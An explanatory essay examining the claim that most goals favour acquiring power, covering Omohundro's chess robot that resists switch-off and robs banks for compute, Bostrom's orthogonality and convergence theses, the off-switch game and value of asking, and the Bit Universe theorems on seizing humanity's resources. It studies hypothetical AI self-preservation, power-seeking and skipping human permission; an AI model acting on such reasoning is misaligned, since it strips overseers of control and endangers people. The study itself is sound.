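# Objections to the claim that most goals favour acquiring power

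## The claim that most goals favour power, and why it would make asking pointless

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of final goals share the same useful means, such as survival, resources and power. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it would help with something else, as a person may want money only in order to travel. Power here means, roughly, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The thesis is central to arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because it seems to let people predict something about a future machine without knowing its final goals. If almost every goal is easier to reach with power, they can expect the machine to have a reason to acquire it.

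One proposed safeguard is to build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to ask before they act. But if every plausible account of what people want favours acquiring power, such a machine gains nothing by asking whether to acquire it.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He used a minimal definition of intelligence, under which a system is intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) chose a chess robot as his test case because it sounds so harmless.

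A change to the robot's software affects every future game, so the robot has reason to improve itself, and to study itself carefully first, since a botched change could spoil all those games. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and other agents can exploit such circular preferences. The robot has reason to protect its goal from alteration, because it would play less chess if it came to care about checkers as well. It also has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no chess at all. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put the point about the off switch in a single conditional, and he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could understand it and explain it to friends.

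The same argument applies to resources. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and more of them generally helps more. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that the chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Its utility function counts only chess wins, so it gives no weight to the victims. Omohundro thought this outcome was avoidable, and wanted designers to give such systems cooperative goals and societies to build laws and enforcement around them.

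### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument the form that most later critics attack. *The Superintelligent Will* defends two complementary theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A machine could be very good at these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

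If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could be clever enough to be dangerous without being wise enough to want decent things. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being who grasped them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack the ability to grasp them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open how easily engineers could give a machine one goal rather than another.

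If goals can be almost anything, behaviour might look unpredictable. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to restore some predictability. Certain attainments, he argues, would raise the chance of achieving the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and from this he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five:

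- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by being there.
- Goal-content integrity. An agent that keeps its present final goals will go on working for them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
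- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any project.

None of this requires the agent to feel an urge. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests one. He points out that nobody would say the typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes helps with many human goals.

He also attaches conditions to the list. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that can't gather resources easily may gain too little to justify the effort, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. The thesis applies most strongly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could send out self-replicating spacecraft using little more than the resources needed to build the first. Even a goal as modest as making 32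 paperclips might then lead to unlimited acquisition, because after making them the agent could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as checking sacrificed nothing it cared about.

Neither author wrote much about power as such in their original papers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of the proposed convergent means count as forms of power, since an agent that survives and has ample information and resources is better able to get what it wants. Tarsney also explains how orthogonality helps make a tendency to seek power dangerous. Successfully training a system to reason well about means does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, or an aversion to power. If instilling the intended values is also hard, engineers cannot be very confident before release that they have removed a default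 tendency to seek power. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, raise the same concern about neural networks that learn from human feedback. They expect that sufficiently capable networks could acquire unintended goals that reach well beyond the training tasks, and could pursue them by gathering resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown.

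The claim that most goals favour power has several versions of different strength. The usefulness claim is that having power would help achieve most goals. The pursuit claim is that agents with most goals would rationally seek power after weighing all the costs and alternatives. Gallow separates the two in *Instrumental Divergence* because Bostrom's definition moves from one to the other in a single sentence. Predictions of disaster rest on a still stronger version, the catastrophic pursuit claim, which is that agents with most goals would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

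### Expected utility

Both the thesis and most of the objections to it rely on a standard account of rational choice. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how well that outcome satisfies the agent's goals. When the agent does not know which outcome an act will have, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the act's expected utility. On this account, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

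The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is greater than 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

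The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet is worth 2, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 8, the walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An argument that power is good for a goal must therefore show how good it is, and compared with what. The account does not restrict what the goal may be, so a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist can both maximise expected utility.

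### An agent that can ask

So far the agent has known its own goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a machine that aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that person's utility function is, since people cannot write theirs down correctly. An uncertain agent, in this sense, serves its principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) and divides its probability among several accounts of what they value, called value hypotheses.

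In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the act being good for the human and some to it being bad.

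Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she says no, nothing happens and the utility is 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

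That gain of 8 is the value of asking. In general, for hypotheses h with probabilities p(h) and acts a with utilities u(a, h), the value of a complete and truthful answer is

Σₕ p(h) · maxₐ u(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ p(h) · u(a, h)

The term on the left is the agent's expected utility if it learns which hypothesis is true before choosing. It is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability times the utility of the best act if that hypothesis is true. The term on the right is the agent's expected utility if it has to choose without knowing the answer, and so takes the single act that is best on average. The formula leaves out any utility the agent loses by asking.

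This quantity is standard well outside AI, and decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information. *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, an article on its use in ecology, credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) use it to judge which uncertainties in a health model deserve further study. In the umbrella example, a walker with a perfect forecast takes the umbrella on wet days and leaves it on dry ones, for an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Without a forecast, the best available expected value is 5, so the forecast is worth 2.

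The value of asking is never negative for an agent that meets the formula's assumptions. Neth traces a more general result, which also covers partial information, to the statistician I. J. Good in 1967. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning is free and leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged, and that the agent is certain to update its probabilities on new evidence by the standard rule.

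### When every hypothesis gives the same advice

However, asking can be worthless even to an agent that is very unsure what its principals value. As Bostrom mentions in a footnote, information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. Suppose such an agent has three hypotheses about what its principals value and must choose whether to acquire power.

| Value hypothesis | Probability | Acquire power | Leave it alone |
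|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | 3 |
| Expected utility | | 8.6 | 4.3 |

Without an answer, the agent does best to acquire power, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.6. If it asks first, it acquires power whatever the answer, and gets 10 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C. Weighted by their probabilities, these again come to 8.6. The agent learns something about its principals, but asking adds no expected value because the answer doesn't change what the agent does.

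Let a* be the act that is best on average. The value of asking is the sum, over all hypotheses h, of p(h) times the amount by which a* falls short of the best act under h. No shortfall can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when a* is best under every hypothesis with nonzero probability. In the table, acquiring power meets that condition, and it would still do so if the probabilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A vague or partial answer is worth no more than a full one, because an act that is best under every hypothesis is best under any weighting of them.

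The off-switch game leads to the same conclusion. In that game, the incentive to wait is the smaller of two quantities: the expected benefit of the act in the cases where it is good, and the expected harm avoided in the cases where it is bad. For Rob's hotel these are 18 and 8, so the incentive is 8. In the table, acquiring power is worth 5, 4 or 3 more than leaving it alone. Since acquiring it is never bad, waiting avoids no harm and the incentive to wait is zero.

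An agent in this position may still have many other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example, in which people congratulate themselves on an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences, and the AI announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, though it is not quite sure which colour that is. People's answers could change the colour it chooses but not its plan to make paperclips.

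If asking has any downside, an agent that expects to learn nothing useful from it does better not to ask. The agent can lose more than time by handing over the decision, because the principals may refuse by mistake. Suppose the principals in the table would do so one time in ten, whichever hypothesis is true. Waiting for permission then yields 0.9 × 8.6 + 0.1 × 4.3 = 8.17, which is 0.43 less than going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related result for a machine that is certain of the human's utility function: waiting is optimal only if the human decides rationally. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. An agent whose hypotheses all recommend power would see itself in the car's position, because it would expect human control to add only the risk of a mistake.

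Each value hypothesis is itself a candidate goal, so if acquiring power is the best option under nearly every goal, it will also be best under nearly every hypothesis the uncertain agent considers. The objections cast doubt on that agreement. Acquiring power has to come out best even after subtracting its drawbacks, including the resistance it provokes, and "power" has to mean the same act under every hypothesis. If leaving power alone is better under even one hypothesis with some probability, the agent may still acquire power when it has to choose in ignorance, but the answer to its question now has some value.

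## A simple errand: when gaining power costs more than it returns

Gallow describes a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia could first make itself smarter, develop new technology or hoard resources. These would all make it better able to do many things, but they would delay the milk. Gallow concludes that it would be irrational for Sia to pursue any of them.

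One harmless errand does not refute a thesis about most goals, as Gallow acknowledges. But it does show the difference between having power and acquiring it. If Sia already owned a fleet of delivery vans, it would be no worse off and might even arrive sooner, but it has no reason to spend the morning acquiring one.

### From having power to seeking it

The usefulness claim is about the value of having power, and the pursuit claim is about whether it is rational to seek it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one. He values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail. To predict whether an agent will seek power, one has to know what seeking it would require, how likely it is to work, and what else the agent could do instead. Gallow thinks the common phrase "will be incentivised"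 makes this easy to miss. People argue that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain some advantage, meaning that the advantage would be useful to it, and then conclude that the machine will probably go after it.

A definition can make the usefulness claim true without making it informative. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then more power is useful to every agent. Gallow points out that birthday candles without drawbacks would be useful to every agent too, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to have them. What counts as power in this sense also depends on the agent's goal, so a machine can gain power without humanity losing any. Other writers define power as having more options. On that definition even the usefulness claim is doubtful, because more options take longer to consider, and an agent with more options than its neighbours may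 attract resentment and competition.

A definition of convergence can also take the drawbacks of gaining power into account from the start. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines a type of strategy as convergent if the best policies for most compactly describable goals are likely to be of that type. The best policy for fetching milk is to go to the shop, so a detour to gather resources would not qualify merely because the resources would be useful. This definition avoids the faulty inference, but anyone who uses it still has to show that acquiring power is part of the best policy for most goals.

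Even if the pursuit claim were true, it would not be enough to predict a catastrophe, because it does not specify how much power agents would seek or what they would give up for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, therefore adds the catastrophic pursuit claim as a separate step. He seeks a little power himself, in the form of a monthly salary. More money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. Hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find it unappealing even if they could have it.

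Expected utility theory can represent an agent with several goals, for example by adding up how much utility an outcome provides under each goal. Such an agent robs the bank if the money adds more utility than violating its scruples takes away. Thorstad describes two ways a machine making this calculation could favour disempowering humanity. It might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or it might value achievable levels of some other goal so highly that the gain far outweighs the loss.

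Thorstad's example shows that whether an agent would take power at humanity's expense depends on what else the agent cares about and how much, not only on how useful power is. It does not show that machines with several goals would be safe, because the scruples in the example are human ones. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could have many goals and still have no regard for people.

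### When an investment pays

Time is the easiest cost to calculate. Suppose an agent has T steps in which to work and completes one unit of work per step. It can first spend c steps gaining power, after which it works m times as fast. If it doesn't invest, it completes T units. If it does, it has T − c steps left and completes m(T − c) units. Investing wins when

m(T − c) > T, which is the same as T > mc/(m − 1).

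If ten steps of preparation double the agent's speed, then m = 2 and c = 10, and the task must last more than 20 steps for the preparation to be worthwhile. A larger multiplier lowers this threshold, but never below c. An agent with only ten steps gains nothing from ten steps of preparation, even if that preparation would make it a million times faster.

The threshold is the same when the amount of work is fixed and the agent wants to finish early, as Sia does. Suppose the trip takes 12 minutes on foot, and Sia could spend 10 minutes repairing a bicycle and then travel twice as fast. The milk would arrive after 10 + 6 = 16 minutes, 4 minutes later than if Sia had walked. But if the customer wants milk on 100 mornings, the repair cuts the total time from 1,200 minutes to 610. An assistant that did not know whether its principals wanted one delivery or 100 would have a reason to ask before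 repairing the bicycle.

Agents can also choose how much power to acquire. Suppose the agent could either spend 10 steps to double its speed, as before, or spend 1,000 steps to become 100 times as fast. The table shows how many units of work the agent completes.

| Steps available | No investment | Small investment (10 steps, speed × 2) | Large investment (1,000 steps, speed × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
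| 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 | 0 |
| 1,015 | 1,015 | 2,010 | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,980 | 100,000 |

With fewer than 20 steps, the agent does best by investing nothing. Between 20 and about 1,020 steps, the small investment is best, and beyond that the large one is.

If the agent can repeat the small investment on the same terms, it should keep doubling its speed as long as more than 20 steps remain. With 100 steps, it would spend the first 80 acquiring power, doubling its speed eight times, and then complete 20 × 256 = 5,120 units in the last 20. But repeated investments rarely keep giving the same return. If each doubling takes twice as many steps as the one before, the agent does best to stop after two doublings and work for the remaining 70 steps, completing 280 units. How much power is worth acquiring therefore depends on how fast the returns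 fall as well as on how long the task lasts.

### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin also argues that a comparison is needed, starting from the philosophy of reasons. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's conclusion follows from this view if acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means, because he thinks nobody should accept so alarming a conclusion on intuition, even though the premise sounds obvious given that spare energy can always be traded for something else.

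On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving that goal above some baseline. The right baseline is hard to find, and Sharadin considers three candidates, using the career of an academic called Artie as an example.

- The chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but its chance of success cannot be higher than itself.
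- The chance of success if the agent does not perform the act. Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean will secure the job, and Artie will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees the job without raising its probability.
- The chance of success just before the act. Artie's chance of tenure is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance beforehand is about 0.91. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 0.75 and so would count as harming his prospects, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

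Behrends and DiPaolo (2016), in *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, conclude that nobody has yet offered a satisfactory probabilistic account of promotion. Sharadin favours giving up the search for a single baseline and always comparing one act with another, a remedy he developed with Finnur Dellsén. Publishing sporadically then promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons become comparative too. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, borrows the example of a friend's birthday, which is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake.

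A harmless claim about what an agent has reason to do can sound frightening when it leaves out the alternative. Sharadin observes that, for almost any goal Brett might have, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This is worrying only if Brett is likely to have no other options. Likewise, nearly any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but few agents will ever have only those two options. The worrying claim is that nearly any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming extremely rich.

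The table supports his point for tasks of medium length. With 1,015 steps, no investment yields 1,015 units, the large investment yields 1,500, and the small one yields 2,010. Someone who compared great power only with no power would therefore choose the large investment and miss the better option.

The gum example is less secure. A buyer with a million dollars could slightly raise the chance of success by paying people to stand by with gum at several shops, in case the first had run out. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips is similar, because the agent can always use more resources to recount them. Sharadin suspects that such reasons to acquire resources, if they exist, are usually extremely weak. A weak reason is enough to move an agent that loses nothing by acquiring resources, but almost any drawback outweighs it, so a modest goal protects people only if seeking power has some drawback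 for the agent. Sharadin also remarks that a guaranteed basic income could spare agents the choice between extreme resources and none. An agent that wants as many decimals of pi as possible would still have to choose between extreme resources and its basic income.

The fit-based account replaces probability with how well the world fits the goal. An act promotes a goal if the world in which the agent performs it fits the goal better than the world did before. If an agent wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99 per cent of them fits that goal better than one in which it has counted half. The account is appealing partly because it covers goals nobody can achieve. Their probability stays at zero whatever the agent does, but the agent can still get closer to them.

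Sharadin argues that gaining resources does not in itself make the world fit a goal better. If his goal is to buy a stick of gum, and he has a million dollars and gains one more, the world is no closer to one in which he has bought the gum. Gaining resources improves the fit only if the goal itself mentions resources, and Bostrom's argument was supposed to work for goals that don't.

Taken at face value, this reasoning also implies that ordinary means don't promote goals. When Sharadin walks to the corner shop to buy gum, he has no more gum on arrival than when he set out. If the walk promotes his goal because it leads to a purchase, then building a counting machine promotes the sand-counter's goal because of the grains it will count. Sharadin partly allows for this, granting that resources could make a complete count more likely and that defenders of fit-based accounts usually combine them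 with probability in some way.

Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, combine the two by comparing acts according to their expected fit, a weighted average over possible outcomes. Suppose the beach has 10,000 grains, and the agent has 100 steps and counts one grain per step. It will count 100 grains without investing and 180 if it first spends ten steps to double its speed. The probability of a complete count is zero either way. Investing therefore does not promote the goal on a purely probabilistic account, but it does on the expected-fit account, because it raises the fit from 1 to 1.8 per cent. Resources can thus promote a goal whose content does not include them, on the version of the fit-based account that Sharadin himself calls superior.

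The remaining issue is how extreme resources compare with moderate ones, which Sharadin says the combined account must also address. This demand is sound, and it amounts to asking whether acquiring extreme resources has a higher expected utility than everything else the agent could do. A theory of promotion helps show that this comparison is missing, but the answer depends on the agent's goal and on what the agent would have to give up to acquire the resources.

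### Low costs and open-ended goals

One reply to the milk example is that gaining power would cost a superintelligence little. Gallow has heard this in conversation, and he answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the machine's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions.

Gallow's point is persuasive about side effects. We can't tell whether an agent minds polluting a river or frightening its customers just from knowing that it is highly intelligent. But the point gives no reason to think the agent will mind, and so no reason to expect high costs.

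Time is different, because the number of steps an agent needs to gain some power depends on its abilities as well as its desires. Greater intelligence might well reduce that number whatever the goal, but it would also shorten the errand. If Sia does everything 100 times as fast, the walk takes 7.2 seconds and the repair and ride together take 9.6, so the repair still wastes time. Faster preparation can change the decision if intelligence speeds up gaining power more than it speeds up the errand, or if the agent has a fixed period to fill and always wants more done. Suppose an agent has 15 steps and completes one unit of work per step. If it spent ten steps doubling its speed, it would complete only 10 units, but if the doubling took one step, it would complete 28.

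Tarsney likewise finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In the calculation, such an agent has a fair chance of obtaining a large multiplier.

Defenders of the thesis can also reply that errands are the wrong examples, because many goals are open-ended. Arbital's example is a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. That task has no natural end, even though it sounds as modest as delivering milk, so an investment has plenty of time to produce a net gain. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of Gallow's paper, proposed a model with a million time steps in which one step spent improving technology makes every later change to the world ten times as large. With m = 10 and c = 1, investing produces more total change in any task longer than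 10/9 of a step. Over a million steps, the total change is 9,999,990 units with the investment and 1,000,000 without it.

The reader thought that the vast majority of randomly drawn utility functions would favour the investment. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what random desires would favour in that model. The calculation counts only how much change an agent can make, so it settles whether to invest for agents that always want more change. Whether most randomly drawn desires are like that depends on the probability distribution over goals.

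Sharadin makes a similar point about open-ended goals in general. Even if extreme resources promote all such goals, Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents with almost any goal, so he would have to show that most of their possible goals are open-ended. Sharadin sees no reason to believe this. The objection is fair against a claim about almost all goals, but it is less reassuring about any particular machine, because an engineer could give that machine an open-ended goal however rare such goals are among possible goals.

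He also argues that pursuing extreme resources may be a poor way to serve even an open-ended goal, because the attempt is harder than a modest one and can fail in more devastating ways. Suppose an attempt to double the agent's speed succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the whole project. The expected output is 0.5 × 2(T − 10) = T − 10. This is less than T however long the task is, so the agent can expect to produce more by not making the attempt.

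A large enough payoff can justify a small chance of success. Suppose the agent must choose between the safe small investment and an attempt at the large one that leaves it with nothing if it fails. With a million steps, the small investment yields 1,999,980 units. The large one has an expected yield of 2,997,000 units even if its chance of success is only 3 per cent. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to its output would take the gamble, despite a 97 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. An agent that needs only 1,000 units would refuse, because the small investment is certain to provide them.

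## The Bit Universe: taking resources that others hold

Sia needs only time to repair a bicycle. But many of the resources a powerful agent could use already belong to someone, and taking them may harm the owners or start a fight. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) present an early mathematical model of the choice between using such resources and leaving them alone. They argue against, among other things, the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

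### Regions and cheap lunches

The model's universe has n regions, and each region i is in some state sᵢ. At every step, the agent divides its stock of resources among the regions and chooses an act for each one. It can also keep some resources back. The acts available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there. Each act changes the region's state and returns some resources, which may be more or fewer than the agent put in. The agent adds these to its stock, so it can take energy from one region and use it in another.

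The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the plan with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same in every state.

A "cheap lunch" is a way of using a region that returns at least what the agent put in and, at some point, more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than the example, because every step has to return whatever went into it.

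Let h be the region where people live, and let Δ be the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst states of h. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from h. Let v be the utility it can get from them with the proceeds of some cheap lunch in h, provided the lunch doesn't use up anything the other regions need. The three theorems are then:

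- Theorem 1. If Δ = 0 and some optimal plan leaves room for a cheap lunch in h, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from h.
- Theorem 2. If Δ = 0 and v > u, then every optimal plan takes new resources from h.
- Theorem 3. If v > u + Δ, then every optimal plan takes new resources from h, even though the agent may care about h.

The proof of Theorem 3 compares two kinds of plan. A plan that takes nothing from h gets at most u from the other regions, plus at most the utility of the best state of h. A plan that includes the lunch gets v, plus at least the utility of the worst state of h. The plan that includes the lunch therefore has higher utility whenever v − u is greater than Δ. Theorem 2 is the case where Δ is zero.

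"Takes new resources" here includes trade as well as force. An agent that bought energy from the people in h, and gained more than it paid, would satisfy the theorems just as well as one that drove them out.

### A small Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region at the end, multiplied by that region's weight.

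Suppose the home region, where people live, has the bits 1111 and weight w, and the factory region has the bits 0000 and weight 1. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the home region alone, it has to burn two factory bits to set the other two to 1. If it burns all four home bits, it can set all four factory bits to 1. If it burns two home bits and one factory bit, it can set the remaining three factory bits to 1.

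| Weight of the home region (w) | Leave home alone (2 + 4w) | Burn two home bits (3 + 2w) | Burn all four (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The agent burns the whole home region if w is below 0.5 and spares it if w is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since u = 2, v = 4 and Δ = 4w.

At a weight of 0.75, the agent cares less about a home bit than a factory bit, yet it leaves the home region alone. The factory has its own fuel, so burning two home bits gains only one extra 1 there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a similar case where the agent burns a 0 in a region it values more to spare a 1 in a region it values less. The agent's choice depends on how much the stolen energy adds to what it could have done anyway.

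The weight also determines whether asking is worthwhile. An agent that thought weights of 0.25 and 0.75 equally likely would expect a utility of 4 from any of the three plans. If it could ask first, it would burn everything in one case and nothing in the other, and its expected utility would rise to 4.5.

A high weight doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Suppose the home region reads 1010, the residents like it that way, and the agent gives it a weight of 2. Leaving it alone yields 4 from the home region and 2 from the factory, for a total of 6. The agent can get 9 by burning three factory bits and using the energy to set both home 0s and the last factory bit to 1. The agent takes nothing from the residents and gives their region twice the weight of the factory, but it destroys the pattern they valued. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its values, the agent will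 not leave the human region alone. In the Bit Universe that is true unless the region already looks the way the agent wants, like the one that read 1111.

### Trade-offs and total loss

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising. Predictably, a machine with no concern for people would treat them badly, just as Thorstad cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But the argument for danger is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including those that do care about people.

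Theorem 3 covers some of those, but Thorstad objects that it establishes only a trade-off. The agent will sometimes move resources out of the human region because it can do more good elsewhere, by its own standards. Most decision-makers make such trade-offs, and often they should. To support the catastrophic pursuit claim, Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have to show that the agent is likely to find a trade that takes enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that it would prefer to make that trade.

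A change to the example shows that he is right about the theorem. Suppose the home region again reads 1111, but the agent values the first two home 1s at 0.75 each and any further ones at only 0.15 each. The regional model allows such a utility function, although the Bit Universe, with its fixed weights, does not. Leaving the home region alone is now worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, burning two bits is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and burning all four is still worth 4. The condition of Theorem 3 holds, because 4 is greater than 2 + 1.8. The agent does take resources from the home region, but it stops after burning two bits. It burns all four in the original example only because the fourth home bit is worth no less to it than the first.

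Thorstad also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the machine's designers, who could give the human region a large weight. This is a good reply to the version in which the agent burns people's resources, but a weaker one to the 1010 case, where the weight is already large and the problem is that the agent values the wrong thing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that kind of error because human preferences are complicated and a machine's are likely to be independent of them. Thorstad is correct that this expectation, which is a claim about how hard it is to instil the intended goals, goes well beyond their theorems.

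Thorstad suggests other remedies, including risk aversion, limits on how large utilities can get, and moral constraints. One is to have the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. If burning the home region has a utility of 4 and γ = 0.1, its score falls to 0.4, below the 2 for leaving the region alone. But unlike ordinary expected utility, this rule depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If we subtract 5 from every utility, burning scores −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 and leaving the region alone, with γ = 1, scores −3, so the rule recommends burning it. Thorstad's alternative, ignoring any act whose γ falls below some threshold, avoids this problem, though it still needs an agent that estimates γ honestly and well.

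Tarsney's more general reservation is that the theorems can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations, because they assume a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how resources move between them.

### Resistance

Two agents can't burn the same bit, so in the Bit Universe one party's gain in energy can be another's loss. But one party's gain in power isn't always another's loss. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend could bring about any order, and so has absolute power over the pizza, without anyone losing anything.

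The example relies on the friends' willingness to defer. If people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting the order they want only if the others can't block it. Tarsney concludes that power is then at least partly rivalrous, but he leaves open exactly when an agent seeking power for itself would also seek to disempower others. An agent can learn chemistry from people without reducing what they know, but taking their land or making sure they can't switch it off would deprive them of something, and they may well resist.

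The theorems leave out resistance by assuming a "cheap lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that someone could argue that machines would leave people alone because the resources in the human region aren't worth what it would take to acquire them. They think this is implausible for Earth. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. Richer supplies elsewhere wouldn't protect the planet, because an agent could take both. They add that humans have easily gained a surplus from the biosphere. But that surplus came largely from plants, animals and minerals that could not organise a defence, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to take the planet from people who can.

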